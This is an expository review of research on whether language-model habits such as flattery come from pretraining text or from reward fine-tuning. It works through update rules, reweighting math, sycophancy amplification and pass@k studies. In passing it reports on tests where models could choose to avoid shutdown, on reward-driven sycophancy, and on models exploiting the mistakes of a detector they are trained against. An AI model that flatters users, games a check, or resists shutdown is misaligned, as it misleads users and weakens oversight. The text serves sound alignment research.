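# Predictive pretraining and reward fine-tuning as sources of language-model dispositions

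## The question and the stages of training

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Developers build such a model in stages. In the longest stage, the network learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, partly by having it imitate chosen answers and partly by rewarding answers that score well. The finished model has habits, such as flattering or contradicting users, refusing some requests and not others, hedging, and apologising. Researchers disagree about which part of the training produces these habits.

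A *disposition* is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. A *capability* is what a model can do when it tries. Nearly any current model has the capability to write a cruel letter when a novelist asks for one. A tendency to send cruel replies to ordinary users would be a disposition. Tests for the two differ. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gave models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Picking either action takes no special skill, so the score reflects what a model tends to choose.

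If dispositions come mainly from the text a model learned to predict, developers can shape them by choosing that text. Tice and colleagues trained models from scratch and cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% by making about 1% of the training text synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI. If dispositions come mainly from reward, developers need to focus on the scoring, and a cleaner corpus will not help much. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) observe in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that tracing flattery to human ratings places the blame on users' tastes, while tracing it to training text places the blame on the developers who chose the text. Neuroscientists face a related puzzle, because dopamine, long described as the brain's reward signal, also appears to teach animals associations that involve no reward.

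### From raw text to an assistant

Commercial developers rarely publish their full training recipes, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published theirs in *Olmo 3*, along with the data and the intermediate versions of the model. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model is therefore a convenient example.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the network reads a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the token actually in the passage a little more probable. Olmo 3's corpus held 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text, and the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.5 trillion of them. No one labels the passages as good or bad conduct. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that to continue a forum argument well, a network has to model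 the people arguing, including their goals and temperaments, as well as the grammar, and that later training mostly picks out and refines one such character.

*Midtraining* is a late part of predictive training that uses less text, selected more carefully. The term is used loosely, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) supplies its own working definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, with a heavy share of mathematics and code. The team deliberately included instructions with answers, as well as "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning), some of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

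One of the team's trial runs shows how easily a model can pick up a habit by learning to predict text. The training data still contained the special markers that separate the speakers in a chat. The model then produced those markers in its own answers, and its score on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 49 to 0, mainly because the grading program could no longer read the answers. The model may well have still been able to do the arithmetic. The team removed the markers from the training data.

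A short further run on long documents produces the *base model*. It can already act as a crude assistant if someone formats the input as a dialogue for it to continue, but it does not reliably keep to that role. When Yang and colleagues tested base models, they had to discard outputs in which the model had started making up its own questions.

All training after the base model is called *post-training*, and it usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, token by token. Olmo 3's reasoning model trained on about 2.25 million such examples. Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The Olmo team filtered out answers that mentioned other developers, as well as reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. This precaution is sensible if imitation passes on dispositions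 along with skills.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) adds a score to training. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model from before this step. Let *h* be how much more the model favours the preferred answer than the frozen copy does, measured in log-probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a factor σ(−β*h*) scales the training update for every token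 in both answers, where σ is the logistic function and β a constant. The factor starts at one half and shrinks towards zero as *h* grows.

Preference data does not have to come from people's judgments. For example, Olmo 3's training used 200,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about one-fiftieth the size.

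*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces human judgment with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, Olmo 3's checker returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. The team's method builds on GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25, and each answer's score is its difference from that mean, so correct answers get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing, so the team drops such groups. Despite the method's name, about a fifth of the roughly 100,000 prompts were general chat, where another language model graded the answer between 0 and 1.

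Predictive training took about 47 days on the team's cluster, and post-training took about nine. These durations don't measure how much each stage influenced the model. After the first release, the team continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days on fewer machines, and the model's score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

### Two update rules

The network assigns each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Probabilities must sum to one, so when one rises, the others must fall in total. Below, *p*(*v*) is the current probability of token *v*. Apart from a step-size factor, training changes the logits as follows.

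- **Prediction.** The data contain token *x*. The logit of *x* moves by 1 − *p*(*x*), and the logit of every other token *v* moves by −*p*(*v*).
- **Policy gradient.** The model itself samples token *a*, and the outcome earns a number *A*, positive if it was better than expected and negative if worse. The logit of *a* moves by (1 − *p*(*a*)) × *A*, and the logit of every other token *v* moves by −*p*(*v*) × *A*.

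*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) derives the policy-gradient form. This form becomes the prediction rule when *A* is 1 and the token comes from a dataset.

Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the model to confirm. The model assigns a 60% probability to opening with "Yes", 30% to "No" and 10% to "Well".

Under prediction, say the training text has "No" at this point. The logits move by +0.7 for "No", −0.6 for "Yes" and −0.1 for "Well". Under a policy gradient nobody supplies a token. The model samples one, most likely "Yes". If the scorer is a user who enjoys agreement, *A* might be +1, and the moves are +0.4 for "Yes", −0.3 for "No" and −0.1 for "Well". If the scorer is a fact-checker, *A* might be −1, and every sign flips. With a step size of one, the new probabilities are:

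| Opening token | Before | Prediction, text has "No" | Sampled "Yes", scored +1 | Sampled "Yes", scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 60% | 32% | 74% | 44% |
| "No" | 30% | 59% | 18% | 44% |
| "Well" | 10% | 9% | 7% | 12% |

The last column matters most for the question of dispositions. A penalty on "Yes" doesn't specify what the model should have written, so the freed probability goes to the alternatives in proportion to what they already had, and "No" gains three times as much as "Well". What the model learned before the reward stage therefore determines which alternatives gain most. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model only by penalizing its wrong answers, without reinforcing right ones. Its accuracy on a standard set of competition problems rose from 63.2%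 to 75.7%. The model was already strong in mathematics, and the method should work less well where earlier training left no good alternative.

The two rules differ more in how they treat rare behaviour. Prediction raises a token's probability every time the token appears in the data, however low that probability is, while a policy gradient can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose the scorer gives 1 for "Well" and 0 for anything else. The model samples "Well" one time in ten, so the average upward push is a tenth of what prediction would give. For a token sampled one time in a thousand, it is a thousandth. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes next-token prediction as equivalent to a reward scheme that gives the correct token a reward equal to the inverse of its probability and gives every other token zero. Good demonstrations can therefore teach a model something it almost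 never does, while reward works fastest on behaviour the model already produces fairly often.

Reward is also coarse because, as Zhu and colleagues note, every token of an answer in RLVR receives the same reward. Rewarding a correct proof therefore makes its courteous opening phrase more likely, along with its algebra. If courtesy is equally common in right and wrong answers, these effects roughly cancel over many samples. If it tends to be more common in right answers, or if the scorer rates courteous answers higher, training makes the model more courteous, whether or not anyone intended that.

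Under either rule, the training program changes the logits only by changing the network's weights. The network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on an example about Sydney can change how the model answers a question about medicine. Without this effect, the model would have a long list of memorised replies and few dispositions to explain.

### Stage, objective and data

People often frame the debate as pretraining against reward. The phrase runs together *when* training happens, *what* it optimises and *whose text* it uses.

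| Step | Stage | Objective | Whose text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Before the base model | Prediction | Mostly people's |
| Midtraining | Before the base model | Prediction | Selected text by people and, often, other models |
| SFT | Post-training | Prediction | Example answers by people or other models |
| RLHF | Post-training | Reward | The model's own answers |
| DPO | Post-training | Reward, through preferred and rejected pairs | Often other models' answers |
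| RLVR | Post-training | Reward | The model's own answers |

SFT belongs to post-training but uses the same loss function as pretraining, as *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reruns the later training stages of a small, earlier Olmo model. Its listed settings give midtraining and SFT the same objective, except that SFT counts only the assistant's tokens. A trait that appears after the base-model stage may therefore come from imitating curated answers rather than from reward, which makes SFT a third possible source. Yang and colleagues criticize earlier work on flattery for usually blaming the preference stage without testing the model just before it.

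Each training method does not always occur at its usual stage. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies reinforcement learning before post-training, and the Olmo team trained one variant with reward directly on the base model, without SFT. Such variants let researchers change one factor while holding another fixed.

The same team found an example of this by accident. Further SFT on answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model made their model worse. When they paired those answers with worse ones from the tiny Qwen model and trained with DPO, their model improved. The preferred answers came from the same model both times, and changing the objective reversed the effect. The team mostly measured capability, so the result doesn't directly carry over to dispositions, but it does show that knowing the source of the training text is not enough to predict its effect.

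*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) stresses that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on text from outside the model being trained, even when another model wrote it. That other model may have been trained with reward, as DeepSeek R1 was through reinforcement learning. If reward gave R1 some mannerism and Olmo 3 picked it up by imitating R1's answers, then Olmo 3 learned it through prediction and R1 learned it through reward. Both SFT and reward would then be correct explanations of the mannerism, depending on whether one studies Olmo 3 alone or traces it back to R1.

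### What "source" can mean

People who disagree about where a disposition comes from often use the word "source" in different senses. A claim about the source can mean that the base model could already produce the behaviour, if only once in ten thousand samples (*possibility*). It can also mean that the base model already behaved that way often in ordinary use (*prevalence*), or that the finished model would lack the behaviour if a given stage of training had been different (*dependence*).

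Each claim requires different evidence. Sampling heavily from the base model tests possibility, which is a weak claim because a network trained on much of the web can produce nearly anything. Measuring a rate is enough to establish prevalence, though the rate depends on how one prompts a base model that was never trained to follow instructions. Establishing dependence requires comparing the model with a second one that was trained differently.

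The answer to where a trait comes from can differ depending on whether we ask if it was possible before post-training, if it was common then, or if it depends on pretraining. Suppose a base model flatters in 1% of replies and the released model in 50%. Flattery was possible before post-training but uncommon. The two percentages can't show whether it depends on pretraining, because nobody has trained a comparison model on a corpus without flatterers. Researchers use the term *elicitation* when training makes an existing behaviour more likely rather than creating a new one. The term fits this case but leaves open how much the reward mattered, and the increase from 1% to 50% is most of what a user would notice.

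In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) formally define how a model's behaviour depends on a stage of training. The stage's effect is the difference between the finished model's behaviour and the behaviour it would have shown without that stage's updates. Retraining a large model without one stage takes a lot of computation, so they estimate the effect from records kept during training. For each update in the stage, they estimate how skipping it would have changed the finished model, then add up these changes. To check the estimates, they retrained some small models without the stage in question. The estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.98, depending on the stage, for a language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, but only 0.55 for the earliest stage of an image classifier.

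This weakness matters for the question of dispositions because the method's possible error grows exponentially with the number of steps after the stage being studied, and a great many steps follow pretraining. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work at the scale of large models.

Removing pretraining entirely would leave a network that outputs noise, so every trait depends on pretraining in a trivial sense. The useful comparison is with pretraining on different text, as in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The effect of reward also has to be judged against an alternative, which might be no reward at all or a different scorer.

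### When causes interact

Even with perfect experiments, the question "how much is due to each?" may have no answer. Suppose developers train four models. The corpus either includes or lacks many stories in which servants fawn on their masters, and post-training either does or doesn't reward replies that users enjoy. The (invented) rates of flattery are:

| | No such reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
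| **No such stories** | 1% | 2% |
| **Stories** | 5% | 60% |

Together, stories and reward raise flattery by 59 percentage points. If the stories are added first, flattery rises by 4 points, then by another 55 when the reward is added, so the reward gets 93% of the credit. If the reward is added first, flattery rises by 1 point, then by another 58 when the stories are added, so the stories get 98%. Both calculations use the same four models, so in this example, which factor gets most of the credit depends on the order the analyst chooses.

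Averaging the two orders would attribute 53% of the increase to the stories and 47% to the reward. This evenly splits the 54 of the 59 points that neither cause produces alone, but the even split is a convention, and the experiment doesn't favour it over any other. The problem remains if we use odds instead of percentage points. If the two causes simply multiplied the odds of flattery, the model with both would flatter about 10% of the time, far below 60%. If the bottom-right cell were 6%, the stories would add 4 points and the reward 1 in either order, so an 80–20 split would be meaningful.

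Biologists know this problem from arguments over genes and environment. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes it as widely accepted that it makes no sense to credit one factor over the other in a single individual, because the two are entangled, although one may account for more of the variation across a population. For language models, the split depends heavily on which models are compared. If every company trains on much the same web text, including text about fawning servants, and only some reward pleasing replies, then reward explains all the differences between their models (5% against 60%). If every company uses the reward and their corpora differ, the text explains all the differences (2% against 60%). A survey of released models could accurately report either result, depending on what the companies had in common that year.

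A developer who already has the 60% model can still get a definite answer to the narrower question of what changing one thing would do. Removing the stories lowers flattery to 2%, and removing the reward lowers it to 5%. Since either change nearly eliminates flattery, the developer can choose between them based on cost and what else each would damage.

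## What theory says reward can do to a pretrained model

Developers who train a model with reward often add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In an idealised version of this setup, the exact solution is the starting model with its responses reweighted. People who argue that reward only selects among dispositions supplied by earlier training often rely on this result. But the model that enters the reward stage has usually been through SFT already, so the formula doesn't distinguish the influence of pretraining from that of imitating curated answers.

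### The reweighting formula

Fix a single prompt. Let *b*(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives response *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability that the trained model gives it, and *r*(*y*) its reward. Training tries to maximise

(average of *r* over responses from *p*) − (1/β) × KL(*p*, *b*)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(*p*, *b*) measures how far the trained model *p* has moved from *b*. It is the average of log(*p*(*y*)/*b*(*y*)) over responses sampled from the trained model, and it is zero only when the two models are identical. The constant β sets how much reward counts relative to this movement, so a large β means a weak penalty. (*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses β for the weight of the penalty, the inverse of the β used here.) RLHF and RLVR share this objective and differ only in where the reward comes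 from, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

The best possible trained model, *q*, is

*q*(*y*) = *b*(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *b*(*y*) × exp(β*r*(*y*)) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = (1/β) × [log(*q*(*y*)/*b*(*y*)) + log *Z*]. Substituting this for *r* in the objective cancels the *b* terms and leaves (1/β) × [log *Z* − KL(*p*, *q*)]. Training can't change log *Z*, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when KL(*p*, *q*) is zero, which happens only when *p* equals *q*.

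For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the formula is easiest to use with odds. Suppose every response with the behaviour earns Δ more reward than every response without it. Reward training then multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(βΔ):

| Frequency in the starting model | βΔ = 1 | βΔ = 3 | βΔ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 51% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 13% |
| One in a billion | 3 in a billion | 20 in a billion | 148 in a billion |

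The same reward that makes an occasional habit the normal response leaves the one-in-a-billion behaviour extremely rare. Raising that behaviour's probability to 50% would require a βΔ of about 20.7.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the finished model as the posterior. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the dispositions and reward picks among them, but the reward can still have a large effect. Strong evidence can move the posterior far from the prior, and in the 5% row the reward raises the frequency of a habit from one reply in twenty to almost nine in ten.

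The formula also predicts that two responses with equal reward keep their relative probability. If the starting model uses British spelling three times as often as American, and spelling has no connection with reward, the ideal finished model does the same. A disposition from earlier training should therefore remain unchanged if it neither affects the score nor correlates with something that does.

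A fixed reward advantage also can't produce the interaction in the earlier example of the fawning servants, where reward multiplied the odds of flattery by about 2 in the model without the stories and by about 28 in the model with them. Under the formula, this could happen only if the stories changed the quality of the flattery as well as its frequency, for example by teaching the model a more skilful kind that scored better.

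### When a behaviour grows

Real behaviours don't come with a fixed reward advantage. Some flattering replies score well and others badly. Shapira and colleagues therefore derive a more general result. Let *g*(*y*) be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The change in the behaviour's frequency is

Cov(*g*, exp(β*r*)) / *Z*

with the covariance taken over the starting model's own responses. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The result follows directly from the formula: the new frequency is the average of *g* × exp(β*r*) divided by *Z*, and *Z* is itself the average of exp(β*r*). Subtracting the old frequency leaves a covariance divided by *Z*.

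Since *Z* is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exponentiated reward across the starting model's responses. For instance, courtesy became more common in the earlier example because it accompanied correct proofs.

If the behaviour starts at frequency *f*, its frequency changes by *f*(1 − *f*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)/*Z*, where *m*₁ is the average of exp(β*r*) among responses that show the behaviour and *m*₀ is the average among those that don't. *f*(1 − *f*) is close to zero when the starting model nearly always or almost never shows the behaviour. If a model gives the same correct answer whatever the user believes, there is therefore little sycophancy for reward to amplify.

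When β is small, the direction of change depends only on which group of replies has the higher average reward, but when β is large, exponentiation gives rare, very high scores much more influence. Suppose half of a model's replies flatter the user and each gets a reward of 1. The other half are honest, and one in a hundred of those is brilliant and gets 10, while the rest get 0. Flattery has the higher average, so at β = 0.1 it grows from 50% to 52% of replies. At β = 1 it falls to about 1%, because brilliant honest replies now make up nearly all of the output. Stronger reward training can therefore reverse the effect on a disposition even when the scorer stays the same.

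### From biased raters to a sycophantic model

In RLHF the reward comes from a model fitted to people's comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues study when those comparisons produce a reward that favours flattery. They take prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the belief. They assume the usual Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that raters prefer one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' rewards.

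Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can show which group should get more reward. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters, the mean reward for agreeing responses minus the mean reward for correcting ones equals the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response, averaged over all such pairs. Sycophancy then grows under light reward training whenever this average is positive.

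The learned reward can favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement, because a few responses they strongly dislike can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is grovelling. Overall they prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it is about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

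If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the bias must exceed a margin for the result to be guaranteed. For example, if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is off by an average of two percentage points, the average log-odds must exceed 0.22, which a uniform 56% preference for agreement would satisfy.

The bias need not favour either side of a debate, because raters who like to see users affirmed will reward agreement with whatever view the user holds. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but don't test, that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they share any misconception in the question.

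They did test how often real reward models score agreement above accuracy. Each prompt was a factual question with a false hint added. In one, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and suggests that it does. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses instructed to support the user and 64 instructed to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Some of the difference in scores may reflect style, since the instruction to be supportive probably also made the responses warmer and less hedged.

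Next they checked whether the lean predicts behaviour, using best-of-*N* sampling, in which the model writes *N* responses and the reward model picks the best. This involves no training, and an equivalent covariance result holds for it exactly. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward leaned toward agreement and fell on the others. The test is not fully independent, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses. It could still have failed, because the researchers had measured the lean as an average over another model's responses, whereas best-of-*N* depends on the highest scores.

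Their only evidence from actual reward training is one pair of public models. The version trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it came from. Sycophancy can rise overall even if only a minority of prompts lean toward agreement, because the size of each lean matters as well as the number of prompts.

Finally, they derive the smallest correction that stops reward training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts (1/β) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀) from the reward of every agreeing response, whenever that quantity is positive. This returns agreement to the SFT model's rate and no lower, so if the SFT model endorses 20% of false claims, the corrected model still does. They prove that this correction is optimal but don't train a model with it. The correction also needs a reliable detector of agreement, and models trained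 against a detector tend to exploit its mistakes.

### Behaviour the model never samples

A stronger claim than "reward reweights" is that reward can't create new behaviours, because it reinforces only what the model samples. Every response has some chance of being sampled, since the softmax function never outputs exactly zero, but that chance can be too small to matter in practice. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-billion chance on each attempt, a run that samples eight answers to each of 100,000 prompts has less than a 0.1% chance of producing it even once.

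Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, therefore replace "possible" with "likely enough to turn up in a realistic number of samples", which they call *empirical support*. They compared reasoning models before and after RLVR, letting each try the same problems up to thousands of times, and recorded which problems each solved at least once. One of them, ProRL-1.5B-v2, had an unusually long run of reinforcement learning:

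| | Problems |
|---|---|
| Solved both before and after | 2,388 |
| Solved only after | 48 |
| Solved only before | 175 |
| Solved by neither | 793 |

Losses exceeded gains in the overall totals for every model they tested, even as accuracy on a single attempt improved. The 48 gains don't prove that anything new appeared. Failing 8,192 times in a row is still compatible with a success rate of about one in 2,700. (The next section takes up the dispute over whether such counts measure reasoning ability.)

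The 175 losses are harder to reconcile with the formula. When the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, ideal reweighting multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, which is never below one. Wu and colleagues show that it therefore can't make any problem harder to solve. Sampling luck explains some losses, but real reward training also damaged abilities that ideal reweighting would have preserved. In a separate training run, they found that the number of olympiad problems lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5, a trend that luck probably doesn't explain.

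Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of starting probability more directly, by changing it. The target behaviour was reciting the box-of-chocolates line from *Forrest Gump*. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the line more often, using a mix of film quotes in which the line made up 20%. They trained another copy to avoid the line and left a third copy unchanged. Then they ran reinforcement learning with a reward for producing the whole line. The table gives the frequency of the line before and after.

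| Model | Raised | Unmodified | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

Every model that started at 8% or more ended above 90%, but no model that started at zero learned the line, not even the largest.

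These results support the sampling argument better than the reweighting formula. At the ideal optimum, the same reward and penalty should multiply the odds by the same factor in every model. But among the unmodified models, the odds grew about 27,000-fold in Qwen2-7B and only slightly more than doubled in Qwen2-1.5B. The smaller model's training probably stopped far from its optimum because the model had hardly ever produced the line, and so had hardly ever received a reward. The larger model spent about 40 steps on a plateau before it began to improve quickly. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) derives the same dependence mathematically. For a variant of the policy-gradient method, it shows that the number of steps its guarantee requires is inversely proportional to the starting model's probability of the right response. On this account, a low starting probability mainly makes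 a behaviour slow to learn, and a low enough one makes it too slow to learn within any realistic training budget.

### Building up rare behaviour in steps

A developer can get around the sampling problem by rewarding partial success. Suppose a behaviour needs three unusual moves, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, so the chance of all three together is one in a billion. If the scorer gives credit for each move, the model needs only thousands of samples to produce the first one, and once that is common, it can find the second in thousands more.

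Clay and colleagues tried this. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 49% when they scored each attempt at the film line by how closely its spelling matched the target, and 10% when only the whole line counted. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single competition problem that it initially solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the correct answer raised its success rate to 10%. Giving partial credit for five intermediate steps, with more credit for later steps, raised it to 92%. Some of the solutions combined steps in ways that differed from the reference solution.

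Their results fall somewhat short of their conclusion that reward can teach behaviour with vanishing probability in the starting model. Both successes started from rates of 0.5% or more, which is rare but common enough for sampling to find easily. The unmodified Qwen3-8B started at zero and stayed there even with partial credit. So did the model they had trained against the correct answer to the competition problem, although its average reward rose to about 0.6, the most that an attempt could earn without the right final number. It had apparently learned nearly everything that the scorer credited except the correct answer, which earlier training had suppressed.

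Repeated rounds of training can also build up a rare behaviour. The formula describes one round against a fixed starting model. Some developers periodically reset the reference, as in the ProRL recipe, so that the penalty measures drift from a more recent version. Each reset lets the reward multiply the odds again. With βΔ = 5, a behaviour that starts at one in a billion would reach 33% after four ideal rounds and 99% after five. The "negligible" entries in the first table therefore describe a single round. Over many rounds, the difficulty of sampling such a behaviour in the first place keeps it rare.

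Many of the dispositions people worry about are probably not that rare in a pretrained model. Web text contains plenty of flattery, hedging and evasion, so a model trained to predict it produces some of each. For these habits, the sampling barrier hardly matters and the covariance result is more useful.

### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers may weaken or drop the penalty. Without it, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues stress that even with a perfect reward, the model would then give its single best answer every time. If several responses tie for best, the objective no longer favours those that were more likely under the starting model. Actual runs stop long before that point, and stopping early can have much of the same effect as the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties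 often changed little compared with stopping training once the model had moved a set distance from where it started. Common algorithms also only approximate the objective, even with the penalty.

These changes affect the covariance result less than they affect the formula's exact percentages. Shapira and colleagues show that as β increases, the rate at which a behaviour grows equals its covariance with reward among the responses of the current, partly trained model. A behaviour that initially goes with lower reward can therefore start to grow later, once the model has changed enough that the behaviour goes with higher reward. To predict where training is heading, a developer would need to sample from the model throughout training.

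Training with random rewards can damage a model, even though theory predicts no change. A random reward has no covariance with any behaviour, so with any penalty in place the ideal optimum is the starting model. When Clay and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, its score on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following dropped by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, scores fell on everything they measured. In a limited number of samples, some responses receive more reward than others by chance, and training adjusts the model to those differences. A change in disposition after reward training therefore does not prove that the scorer favoured it.

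The largest gap between theory and practice is that the formula treats every prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Korbak and colleagues also point out that there may be no setting of the weights that produces the ideal distribution. The covariance result covers only prompts that appear in training, but rewarded habits can also turn up on other prompts.

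Sharing weights across prompts weakens the sampling argument too. A behaviour that the model almost never shows on one kind of prompt may be common on another, and rewarding it there can make it more common on both. How far it spreads depends on which situations the network represents as similar, and the network learned most of those similarities by predicting text. Pretraining can therefore shape the effect of reward in ways that the starting probabilities for any single prompt don't capture.

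## Experiments on whether reward training creates new reasoning or draws out old

Most experiments on whether reward can create behaviour use mathematics or programming problems, because a program can check the answers. These experiments measure capability, but a model's score can also rise because its tendencies change. A model that starts working through problems before it answers will score better even if it has learned no new mathematics.

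### Counting problems solved in many attempts

Much of the dispute turns on *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so at large *k* the measure mostly counts the problems that the model can solve at all. To estimate it, researchers sample *n* attempts at each problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. The chance that *k* attempts picked from the *n* include a correct one is

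1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Averaging this over all the problems gives pass@k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each in 2% of attempts, while the reward-trained model solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), the trained model leads by 45% to 2%. With 256 attempts per problem (*k* = 256), where one success is enough, the base model leads by 99% to 50%. If reward training had taught the model to solve problems beyond the base model's reach, the trained model should stay ahead however many attempts each model gets. A base model that catches up therefore suggests that the training drew out reasoning the base model already had.

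*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models on mathematics problems with versions that other groups had trained by reward alone. The base models were Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model of 8 billion. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them once *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at *k* = 128. Results were similar for programming problems and problems with pictures.

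They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and followed both measures as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

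After reward training, the model's accuracy on new problems almost tripled, but the number it could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 43 out of 821. Similarly, on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23 at least once, while a reward-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

With a large *k*, a model may succeed through lucky guesses. Answers in this competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. The base model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such grade-school problems. For the competition, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes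 guess without any working. Of the seven remaining hard problems that the base model solved, five had a sound derivation and one was unclear. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

The catch-up is good evidence about these training runs, but it doesn't show that reward training can never add new reasoning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. They also gave the base models no worked examples. Without them, base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical answers, so some of the gain at *k* = 1 probably came from learning to finish an answer in the required form.

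A model fine-tuned to imitate DeepSeek R1's written reasoning did better on this measure, staying above its base model at every *k*. In these experiments, then, prediction rather than reward training expanded what a model could solve, though the text it learned to predict came from a reward-trained model.

### Amplifying one format

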